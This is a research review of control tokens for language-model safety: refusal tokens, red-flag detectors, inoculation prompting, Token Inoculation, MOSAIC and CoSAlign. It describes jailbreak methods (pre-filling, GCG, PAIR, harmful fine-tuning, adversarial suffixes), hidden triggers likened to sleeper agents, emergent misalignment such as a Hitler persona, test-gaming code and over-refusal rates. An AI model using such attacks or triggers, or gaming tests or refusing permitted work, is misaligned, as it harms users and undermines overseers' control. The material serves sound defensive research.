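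Jain and colleagues measured this error for the single token in three ways. The error was 0.12 when measured against how often the token itself appeared and 0.27 against how often the reply was a refusal. The third measure first rescales the probabilities to the range of refusal rates the model can reach, and it gave an error of 0.13.

They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, here 2. With two tokens, this replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (7 to 1). The three errors fell to 0.11, 0.23 and 0.08.

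Scaling makes the number better calibrated but doesn't help the model tell prompts apart, because it doesn't change their ranking. An operator could get the same set of refusals without scaling by choosing a different T. The gap of 0.23 for actual replies is still large, so an operator has to test each threshold on real prompts to find out its refusal rate.

The probability of a refusal can also be estimated without a special token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities that an ordinary model gives to a list of stock openings, such as "I cannot". *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) criticizes this type of measure because someone has to write the list by hand. On XSTest, Jain and colleagues found that a list of phrases missed some of their models' refusals. A list can also count answers that aren't refusals. The one in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* includes "No," which is how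 a good answer to "Can I take eight paracetamol at once?" should begin. A trained token avoids the need for a list because it puts every wording of a refusal under one label.

### Red flag tokens

A model that predicts a token at the start of its reply has to classify the prompt before it has written any of the reply. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, train models to produce a warning token at any point where a reply is harmful or about to become so. For the paracetamol question, such a model could in principle give advice about safe doses without the token and produce it only if the reply moved on to lethal doses.

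The training data pair harmful prompts with harmful replies. For each reply, the researchers pick a random position i, usually near the beginning, and insert the flag there. The loss has three parts:

L = 3 × L(flag) + D(after) + 8 × D(harmless)

The first part teaches the model to produce the flag:

L(flag) = −Σ log p(flag | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where j runs over the positions from a chosen minimum up to i. The second part, D(after), is the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the flag and the original model's predictions for the same text without it. The third, D(harmless), is the KL divergence from the original model on harmless conversations.

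D(after) is what separates a red flag from a refusal token. It trains the model to carry on after the flag exactly as it would have done otherwise. In the terms used earlier for conditional fine-tuning, the aim is

p(rest of reply | x, flag) = p(rest of reply | x)

which is the condition under which a control token can't steer anything. Xhonneux and colleagues want this, because a model that doesn't have to change its replies is less likely to lose ability. The flag works as a detector, and the operator's software has to withhold the reply.

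The software checks the flag's probability at each position and acts if it exceeds 0.001 (0.01 for the Mistral model), even if the model doesn't generate the flag. At a probability of 0.001, sampling would produce the flag only once in a thousand times, so the method depends on access to the probabilities.

### How well the flags work

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, a Mistral 7B model and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. They disabled the model's refusal mechanism to obtain 32 harmful replies to each HarmBench training prompt, and also used 5,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They then attacked the models with 159 other HarmBench prompts. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold.

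The flags stopped nearly all pre-filling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. They also stopped nearly all sampling attacks, in which the attacker repeats the request up to 16 times in the hope of one bad answer. They did very well against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, but helped only somewhat against GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

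A detector's advantage shows most clearly against pre-filling, in which an attacker writes the start of the reply to skip the point at which a model would normally refuse. On Llama 3.2, the flags defended against pre-filling much better than a form of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model against simulated attacks. Adversarial training also lowered the score on harmless prompts by 4%, while the flags left general ability almost unchanged.

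The study also tests a version with the flag always in first position, which is the closest thing to an outside test of Jain and colleagues' design. This version did only slightly worse than the movable flag on most attacks, but by a wider margin on GCG. Because the token still marked harm instead of predicting a refusal, the comparison tests the token's position rather than refusal tokens themselves.

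The flag's position mattered much more when the attacker could fine-tune the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model with their own data, and about 100 harmful examples can undo its safety training. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag training in a LoRA module, a small set of extra parameters that can be trained separately from the model, and attached it after the attack. The movable flag still detected harmful replies well, but the fixed one did poorly. On a model fine-tuned for school mathematics instead, the module had little effect on accuracy, which was 61.0% without it, 62.2% with it and 59.4% when it was applied twice.

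The flags also worked in conversations longer than those in training. The researchers put harmful requests at the end of 50 harmless chats, some close to 2,000 tokens long, and the flag's probability didn't decline as the chats got longer.

The main open question is how often the software blocks harmless replies. The harmless test set had 159 prompts, and only 40 resembled HarmBench's in form, so it's a much weaker check on over-refusal than XSTest. The software also blocks a reply if the value at any single token crosses the threshold, so longer harmless replies are more likely to be blocked. If each token of a harmless reply had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the software would block about 5% of 500-token replies.

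It is also unclear how much the flag depends on the reply rather than the prompt. L(flag) covers early positions, before much harmful text has appeared, and Xhonneux and colleagues note that this pushes the model to judge the prompt "quite strongly". All the harmful replies in training followed plainly harmful prompts, so the model isn't trained to distinguish a safe answer to an ambiguous question from a dangerous one. The method also assumes that the operator controls the software, because someone with a copy of the model can ignore the flag.

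### Tokens that start a correction

A red flag lets the operator block a reply but doesn't provide a replacement. *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines detection with steering. Its models can generate a special token partway through a reply and then recover from harmful text they have already produced. The rate of harmful output fell from 13.8% to 4.1%, and the researchers also report gains in helpfulness. The method withstood an attack they designed specifically against it.

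Recovery is closer to the behavior wanted on a problematic prompt, since the person still gets an answer. But training on examples of recovery might help even without a special token, so testing the token's effect requires comparing two models trained on the same corrections, one with the token and one without.

The token may not be essential. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei have models monitor and correct their own output during generation, with no extra training. The share of successful attacks fell from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This method and the token-based one were tested differently, so the figures can't show which works better, but they show that a model can catch much of its own harmful output without learning a new token.

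### Models that reason before they reply

Jain and colleagues' model writes the token before anything else. Many newer models write a chain of reasoning before the visible reply, and a token in front of that reasoning would commit the model before it had reasoned about the request.

How much that matters depends on whether the reasoning changes the decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested this directly. The researchers cut a chain of reasoning after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and scored the replies to find where the model settled on refusing or complying. They found that the reasoning does influence refusals. But Ri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that safety behaviour in current reasoning models is much less deliberative than people commonly assume.

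The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts for which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes. On many other prompts, the request itself may determine the outcome, and predicting the token early would do little harm. The prompts on which reasoning changes the outcome probably include the ambiguous ones, where a premature *refuse* or *respond* would do the most harm. For those, the obvious design is to put the token after the reasoning and before the reply, which is roughly where PACT's written classification already appears.

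## Experiments in which the token is left out

A developer may put harmful replies in the training data under a dedicated token and never use that token with the public. This is only safe if the model doesn't also behave harmfully when the token is absent. If every training example has a token, the loss doesn't determine how the model behaves without one. Si and colleagues' model stayed mostly constructive without a token, but that is a single case. More evidence comes from experiments that train a model in one context and deliberately use it in another.

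### Dropping the safety prompt during training

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it less safe. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems, with or without a system prompt that asks for safe answers. They then sent it 400 direct harmful requests, again with or without that prompt. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the last column gives the share of replies that scored 5.

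| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Maths problems solved | Most harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after training gave the worst result, and using it only after training gave the best. Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. One likely reason is that the prompt appeared in training only with straightforward answers to maths problems, so the model learned to associate it with answering whatever it was asked.

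Adding refusals to the training data nearly eliminated harmful replies to direct requests. It worked less well on 100 prompts that begin as a maths problem and end in a harmful request. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 12% of these prompts when the safety prompt was present during both training and use, and to 4% when it was present only during use.

A mismatch between training and use can therefore weaken what a model learned in fine-tuning, and in this case it weakened the bad habits much more than the maths. Such a mismatch could also weaken the effect of a control token. If a "safe" token appears in training mostly beside ordinary compliant chat, the model may learn to associate it with ordinary compliance.

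### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Whereas Lyu and colleagues left a good instruction out of training, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds a bad one. The method is for training data that teach something useful along with something unwanted. The developer adds a sentence to every training prompt that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes as usual, and removes the sentence when the model is deployed. Daniel Tan, whose team was testing the same idea, suggested the method's name.

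Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to every training example, and this sentence works like a control token. Korbak and colleagues had to sort good text from bad before training, but with inoculation prompting the developer only has to know about the flaw in advance and describe it.

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed data:

| Task and model | Flaw in the training replies | Result without the added sentence |
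|---|---|---|
| Coding, Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the test shown in the prompt | With two of the four sentences tried, the model did better than before fine-tuning |
| Rating restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Reviews that mention ambiance always get high scores | The best sentence recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Checking sums, Gemma 2B | The model always agrees with the user, who is always right in training | Most sentences saying that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
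| Replying to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies | Four of the five sentences reduced abuse more than Lyu and colleagues' method did |

Every training example in the coding experiment contained a cheating solution, but the model presumably still learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid Python. Adding unrelated sentences to the training prompts, such as an instruction not to write in C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts isn't enough by itself.

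The method is brittle, however. In the sums task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Early results also suggest that protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

### Why stronger requests protect better

Wichers and colleagues found a way to choose the sentence before any fine-tuning. They measured how strongly each candidate elicited the unwanted behaviour, then compared this with how well it protected the model. The correlations were 0.57 for coding (with Mixtral, a different model), 0.57 for the sums, 0.69 for Reddit and 0.90 for the reviews. The method failed for Qwen 2 in the coding task. That model had not been trained to follow instructions, so no sentence made it cheat, but some sentences still protected it.

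Their explanation is that training has little to teach if the sentence already produces the behaviour. Let T be the level of the behaviour in the training replies and s the level that the sentence draws from the untrained model. The change in default behaviour is then roughly

k × (T − s)

where k is the share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the training replies score 80 out of 100 for hostility, the model normally scores 10, and k is 1. Training without an added sentence raises the default to 80. A sentence that draws out a hostility of 60 leaves a gap of 20, so the default rises only to 30. If the sentence draws out 80, the default doesn't change.

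In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most traits, so the sentence protected the model mainly by leaving it little to learn, rather than by confining what it learned to prompts with the sentence. In the same experiment, a request for playfulness stopped the model from learning playfulness. Because playful replies tend to be empathetic too, the request also stopped the model from learning empathy, which the developers wanted.

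A newly invented control token means nothing to the model, so it draws out no more of the behaviour than usual, and the model still has just as much to learn in training. Under the formula, such a token can protect the default only if k is small, so that the model ties the behaviour to the token's presence. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued in 2026 that such an association also explains part of inoculation prompting's success, because irrelevant but fixed phrases reproduced a substantial share of the benefit. That explanation fits poorly with Wichers and colleagues' results for unrelated sentences, and the balance between the two mechanisms probably varies from one dataset to another.

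### When the behaviour returns

If fine-tuning has tied a behaviour to the training context, a similar context may bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when answering in the format used in training. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. One model still adopted the persona without the prompt, and the researchers excluded that model from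 later tests. The other nine almost never adopted it without the prompt, but gave their name as Hitler nearly every time when the prompt was restored.

The persona also came back with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rate varied between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the request to be funny. The wording of the inoculation prompt used in training also mattered a great deal. With a different one, the persona returned only when the new prompt was very close to it.

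Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. After training on false trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

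Dubiński and colleagues discuss a more favourable report from Anthropic, which these results may help explain. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own output and reasons before answering. But Anthropic measured this without the training prompt, so the figure doesn't include misalignment on prompts that resemble it.

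It would be useful to predict which prompts are dangerous. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on five sets of bad advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. (Some of that 48.1% may be plain obedience, since the prompt asks for malice.)

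They then compared two ways of predicting how strongly other prompts would bring the behaviour back. The strength of the behaviour had a correlation of 0.67 with the prompt's similarity in meaning to the training prompt, and 0.89 with the similarity between the model's internal states just before it replied. In a second experiment, on replies in capital letters, similarity in meaning did not predict the result, while internal similarity had a correlation of 0.90 with it. A developer who reads through a list of prompts for ones that resemble the label will therefore miss some of the dangerous ones.

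*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to repair the inoculated model by training it to give its normal replies even when the inoculation prompt is present. This suits inoculation prompting, because the prompted behaviour is unwanted, but not a model like Si and colleagues', where it would stop the control tokens from switching the model's behaviour.

### Teaching the model what a new token means

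An obvious remedy is to use a token that resembles nothing a user would write, and to teach the model its meaning before training on the harmful data. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this with Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They added a "quarantine" token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave when the token puts them in a special mode for safety research, and behave well otherwise.

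The next step was to fine-tune the model on about 18,000 conversations of risky medical, financial and sports advice, always with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model then gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved 17% of the time in broader tests. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but not the documents or the new token.

The documents therefore reduced leakage, but a good deal remained. O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the system prompt "You are an AI assistant" with one that named a mode in ordinary English, still without the token.

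| Mode in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With "quarantine mode", the benefit of the documents almost disappeared. Before the harmful fine-tuning, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the model must have learned the association from the fine-tuning data. The test didn't include a harmless phrase such as "standard mode", so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the particular words and how much from naming any mode.

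More documents didn't reliably help. With 1.8 billion tokens of documents, the two default rates were 38% and 26%, higher than with 300 million. The method was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion. Plain inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and about as good on the broader tests. In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, however, the token prevented misbehaviour more consistently across training runs.

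### Token Inoculation

Everything so far leaves the model to work out for itself what to do without the label. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, train the default directly. Their method, Token Inoculation, is for subjects such as virology, where the knowledge behind a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge behind a weapon. They start from models that can already chat and train them in two stages:

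1. **Further pretraining.** A program scores each sentence in 5,000 biology papers by whether its wording is closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. It puts the token in front of the sentences nearest the manipulation end, about 40% of the total.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token placed just before the answer. It also learns to refuse 500 of the same questions without the token. About 7,000 ordinary examples complete the mixture.

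The training loss excludes the control token, so the model never learns to generate it. As in Si and colleagues' data, the same question appears with different replies, so the model has to use the token to determine which reply to give. The token's absence tells the model to refuse, a cue that inoculation prompting never provides.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with refusal training alone and with unlearning, which alters a model's parameters to remove knowledge. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The benign ones come from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and cover biology, virology and subjects outside science. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, with RMU and NPO as the unlearning methods:

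| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Benign questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% |

The model kept 93% of its benign score, which fell from 79.7 to 74.2. Refusal training was safer but made the model refuse far too often, though its results varied widely across the three training runs.

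The multiple-choice scores don't clearly show that Token Inoculation is better than RMU. With four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so RMU's 22.9% could mean that the model knew almost nothing. Token Inoculation scores below chance because refusals count as wrong. Questions without answer options are a better test, and on these RMU answered 8.4% of the hazardous questions correctly and Token Inoculation 5.3%. But RMU almost never refused, and at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its replies, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training. A clear refusal is preferable because a wrong answer can still contain dangerous information.

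The 93% is also an average, and the model over-refused more on subjects close to the hazardous one. In the normal chat format, it refused 20% of the general biology questions and 25% of the virology questions, and its accuracy in biology fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. It refused almost no questions outside science. A fair comparison with unlearning should give weight to these refusals, which a virology student would notice.

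Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it refuses to give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54. This moderately supports keeping labelled harmful replies in the data, but the experiment covered only one model and one subject, and the model was still explicitly trained to refuse.

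### The hidden-trigger objection

With the token supplied, the same model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly and refused none. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a single token brings it out. Critics can fairly compare this to a backdoor, like the hidden cue that triggers a sleeper agent. Dubiński and colleagues make this comparison for inoculation prompting, and note that sleeper agents' triggered behaviour could survive further safety training.

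Lee and colleagues assume that the token stays on the server and that users reach the model only through the provider's software. The token works at the start of the model's turn, where users can't write. When the researchers put it in the user's message instead, the model refused 88.8% of the hazardous questions, compared with 86.3% with no token. A provider can also remove the token from the vocabulary used to process users' text, so that typing its name produces only ordinary characters. When the researchers tested this, the refusal rate rose to 97.3%, but the model also refused 78% of the virology questions.

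This works well against a user who has learned the token's name. Like magic tokens, it doesn't protect a model whose parameters are public, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Something other than the token might also bring out the answers. O'Brien and colleagues' model misbehaved in response to plain English words, and Lee and colleagues didn't test the server setup with prompts that merely resemble the marked training text. Explicit refusals when the token is absent may make such leaks rarer, but this needs testing.

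A known token has one advantage over an accidental trigger because the developer can test the model with it. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmful data can create triggers without any label. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in the form of Python code. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that format.

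The objection is therefore weaker when the data already contains harmful examples that nobody can reliably remove, because labelling them at least gives the developer a cue to test. It is stronger when a developer adds harmful replies to create a mode that the public will never use. Leaving those replies out avoids the risk, but if Lee and colleagues are right, it also makes the model's refusals less precise.

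## Comparisons with prompting, preference optimisation and RLHF

A hidden mode is worth its risks only if a written instruction or ordinary training can't do the same job. *MOSAIC*, from March 2026, compares several approaches to refusing topics that the operator has put off limits. These topics are fine for most adults but unsuitable for some users, such as children.

### Switching topics on and off

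The topics are addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. The researchers used a language model to generate requests about each topic, filtered them down to 500 per topic, and added 500 unrelated requests. They checked that mainstream chat models answer these requests by default, so a model that refuses one has learned a new restriction rather than relying on its existing safety training.

MOSAIC trains only its control tokens and leaves the model frozen. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), before processing it. MOSAIC learns a few new embeddings for each topic, none of which matches a word, and puts those for the active topics in front of the prompt. Five tokens per topic come to about 20,500 trained numbers, compared with 33.6 million for the fine-tuned models in the same experiment. The method is closely related to conditional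 fine-tuning because training still makes a reply more probable given a prompt and a control token.

If a prompt falls under an active topic, the target is a fixed refusal and the loss is the usual −log p(y | x, c). If it doesn't, the target is an ordinary answer and the loss has an extra term:

−log p(y | x, c) + λ KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, c))

Here p(· | x) is the frozen model's prediction for every possible next token without the control tokens, and p(· | x, c) is its prediction with them. Using one set of predictions as the target for another is called distillation. Suppose the model would normally refuse a harmless question 1% of the time, and the control tokens raise this to 20%. Considering only whether the reply is a refusal, the KL term is 0.18, and it returns to zero if the rate goes back to 1%. The ordinary loss uses only the next token in the training answer as its target, while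 the KL term gives a target for every possible next token, so the model learns more from each harmless example. Adding more harmless examples was a poor substitute for the KL term, because beyond one for every refusal example, extra ones hardly reduced over-refusal.

The researchers also trained the tokens in combination. When they trained each topic's tokens separately, the tokens no longer worked reliably together, apparently because one topic's tokens suppressed the effects of the others.

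They compared the method with three alternatives. The written instructions were summaries of the forbidden topics, which GPT-5 produced, at a length of roughly 100 tokens per topic. The other two were supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B, with one and then four topics active:

| Method | Correct refusals | Over-refusal | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7%, then 44.5% | 10.2%, then 13.9% | 52.7–53.4% |
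| ORPO | 79.8%, then 76.4% | 29.1%, then 28.7% | 54.2–54.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.4%, then 98.9% | 7.3%, then 6.1% | 54.4–54.7% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per topic | 99.8%, then 100% | 4.3%, then 1.8% | 55.1–55.2% |

The MMLU column covers one to three active topics, and the unmodified model scored 55.2%. None of the trained methods reduced general knowledge much, and the written instructions lowered the score by about two points.

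Written instructions did worse as the list of topics grew. They also did worse on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, where correct refusals fell from 61.7% to 41.9%. Both models are small by current standards, so the 44.5% figure doesn't reliably predict how well a frontier model would follow the same list.

ORPO looks like a badly tuned baseline. Its loss includes the ordinary supervised loss on the better reply, so it should have learned a fixed refusal almost as well as supervised fine-tuning did. The 20-point gap on such an easy target is probably due more to the settings than to preference optimisation.

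### Whether the fine-tuned model had the same information

The narrow gap between MOSAIC and supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. According to *MOSAIC*, the fine-tuned model saw "only coarse positive/negative labels", which suggests that its prompts didn't list the active topics. But without that list, a single model would have to refuse a request for a horror story when horror was off limits and answer the same request when it wasn't, with nothing in the prompt to distinguish the two cases. It couldn't have combined 99% correct refusals with 7% over-refusal if the test counted over-refusal on the inactive topics.

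The researchers may have fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of topics, so an operator with five topics could need up to 31 models. Alternatively, most of the harmless test prompts may have been the unrelated ones. In either case, the experiment doesn't include a model fine-tuned on prompts that name the active topics in ordinary words. It therefore shows only that learned tokens beat written instructions that the model wasn't fine-tuned to follow, not that they beat written instructions in general.

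The test's measure of over-refusal adds more doubt. GPT-5 judged whether each reply answered the request directly and completely, but the software cut replies off after 256 tokens, so some supposed refusals may have been unfinished answers. Over-refusal also fell as more topics became active. The researchers attribute this to training on combinations of topics, but the test may simply get easier, because each additional active topic leaves one fewer that the model could refuse by mistake.

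The training and test prompts came from the same generating process, which tends to overstate how well every trained method works. The target is always the same refusal, so the experiment does not measure constructive replies. A teenager worried about a parent's drinking would probably get the same sentence as one who wanted a cocktail recipe.

### Policies in ordinary words

Adding a topic to MOSAIC takes a few hundred example requests and a short training run. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with one added topic still refused correctly 99.4% of the time and over-refused 2.1% of the time. With written instructions, the operator only has to type a sentence, which can set much finer limits than a topic can.

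In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) tried to keep this flexibility and make models follow the text more reliably. The operator puts a policy in the system prompt after the model's developer has reviewed it. One policy, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The paper also introduced the CoSA score and the CoSApien prompts, which Si and colleagues used to test PACT.

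Their training method, CoSAlign, starts from about 40,000 prompts and pairs each one with four policies. One policy allows none of the risks in the prompt, another allows all of them, and the other two overlap with the prompt's risks only partly or not at all. GPT-4o and a version of it without safety training then write replies, and each reply collects penalties:

- a small penalty for each risk that the policy allows
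- a medium penalty for not answering
- a large penalty for each risk that the policy forbids.

A refusal ranks above an answer with forbidden content but below an answer that uses only allowed content. This ranking produced 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The same prompt appears with policies that call for different replies, so the model has to use the policy to choose its reply, just as Si and colleagues' model has to use its magic token. The policy works like a long control token that the operator can compose.

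Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the better reply in each pair, then applied DPO to the pairs. They used GPT-4o to judge the results. The familiar policies in the table involve risks that appeared in training, while the new ones involve weapons, drugs or sexual content, which were left out of training.

| Method | CoSA score, familiar policies | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | CoSA score, new policies |
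|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 |
| Written policy and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 |

Training helped with policies the model had never seen, although less than with familiar ones. General ability fell slightly, with the average over four tests dropping from 75.2 to 74.3.

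The gap between the last two rows is evidence for preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to be helpful but not to recognise when its help became unsafe, and DPO cut the share of helpful but unsafe replies from 17.2% to 5.2%. In the magic-token experiments, by contrast, supervised co-training did about as well as DPO. The size of the cue may explain the difference. A magic token separates three very different replies to a prompt, whereas two written policies may differ in a single clause, and the rejected replies in DPO show the model what that clause rules out. The DPO version also had an extra stage of training, which could account for part of its gain.

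Models that were good at following instructions in general did not always follow a safety policy. GPT-4o mini scored 0.281 on the whole test with no policy in its prompt, 0.251 with the policy, and 0.222 with the policy and five examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its refusals, and it kept almost all of its ability to follow ordinary instructions. But with a written policy, 24% of its replies on the familiar policies were helpful and unsafe.

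Filtering out unsafe replies didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave another version of Llama-3.1-8B the written policy and replaced every reply that the GPT-4o judge considered unsafe with a refusal. Even with this ideal filter, the model scored only 0.306 on familiar policies, because the filter removed unsafe replies without putting helpful ones in their place.

Human judges rated 77.0% of CoSAlign's replies on CoSApien as helpful and safe, and 8.0% as helpful but unsafe. For the best model given only a written policy and examples, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. CoSApien has only 200 prompts, but its policies are realistic, and red-teaming specialists wrote them independently of the training data.

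These models are now old, and the advantage of special training may shrink as models improve. In Si and colleagues' CoSApien results, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b already came close to PACT, which was trained specifically to follow such policies.

### Trained labels compared with trained words

Neither of those studies trains the same model on the same data twice, once with the signal in words and once with it as a list of labels. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison, but it measures whether a reply expresses a requested concept, not whether the model refuses.

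Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on conversations in which the assistant had to work a given concept into its replies. One version of the prompt asked for the concept in words, and the other used a SteerLM-style list of control units, each with a level. The version with words steered more strongly, although the researchers note that the setup favours it. Control labels therefore don't necessarily steer a model better than sentences, at least after equal training on each.

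The study focuses mainly on a third design, used in Mancelle-3B, a model that Castillo and colleagues built from scratch. It has a separate channel for the operator's signal. In an ordinary model, the signal and the user's message share one stream of text, so the user's words can compete with the signal. In Mancelle-3B, an encoder reads the control units, and the part of the model that writes text can use the encoder's contents but can't change them. The units come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Throughout pretraining, 844 such units described the content of the next stretch of text, extending the good and bad markers that Korbak and colleagues used in 2023.

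The researchers then attacked each design by adding text to the end of the user's message to make the concept disappear. In one attack, a language model repeatedly proposed new suffixes and kept those that worked. In the other, they trained an attacker with reinforcement learning.

| Signal | Concept score kept under repeated suffixes | Concepts broken by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt, after fine-tuning | 85% | 21 of 47 |
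| List of control units in the prompt, after fine-tuning | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 |

Plain prompting held up much worse than fine-tuning against the repeated suffixes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which could be steered about as strongly as Mancelle when not under attack, kept 26% of its score, and SmolLM3-3B kept 19%. The fine-tuned versions use a different base model, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of fine-tuning alone.

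Words did better than labels against the repeated suffixes but worse against the trained attacker. When the researchers optimised a few embeddings to undo the steering, both fine-tuned versions kept only 33% to 42% of their score, while Mancelle kept 81% or more. That attack requires access to the model's internals. An attacker who could also write into several of Mancelle's inner layers removed most of its steering.

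A fairer test of the separate channel compared two smaller models, each with 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

This suggests that where a control token is placed matters more than whether it is a word. A magic token in the system prompt shares the text stream with the user's message, and keeping it secret doesn't stop the user from arguing against it. However, the separate channel has to be there from the start of pretraining, and Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating a small dataset nearly ten times. A requested concept is also much easier to judge than a safe answer, so the result needs repeating with harmful requests.

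### SteerLM as an early alternative to RLHF

In 2023, RLHF was difficult to run outside a few companies, and researchers looked for something simpler. Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) proposed conditional fine-tuning as a replacement in *SteerLM*. Their method labels each training reply with scores from 0 to 9 for attributes such as quality and toxicity. After the first round of fine-tuning, they asked the model for replies of the highest quality, scored what it wrote, and fine-tuned it again on these replies, labelled with their actual scores.

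The second round gives the method some of the benefit that RLHF gets from training on the model's own samples. The model learns from the scores its replies received rather than the scores it was asked for, so a failed attempt at a good reply still has an accurate label.

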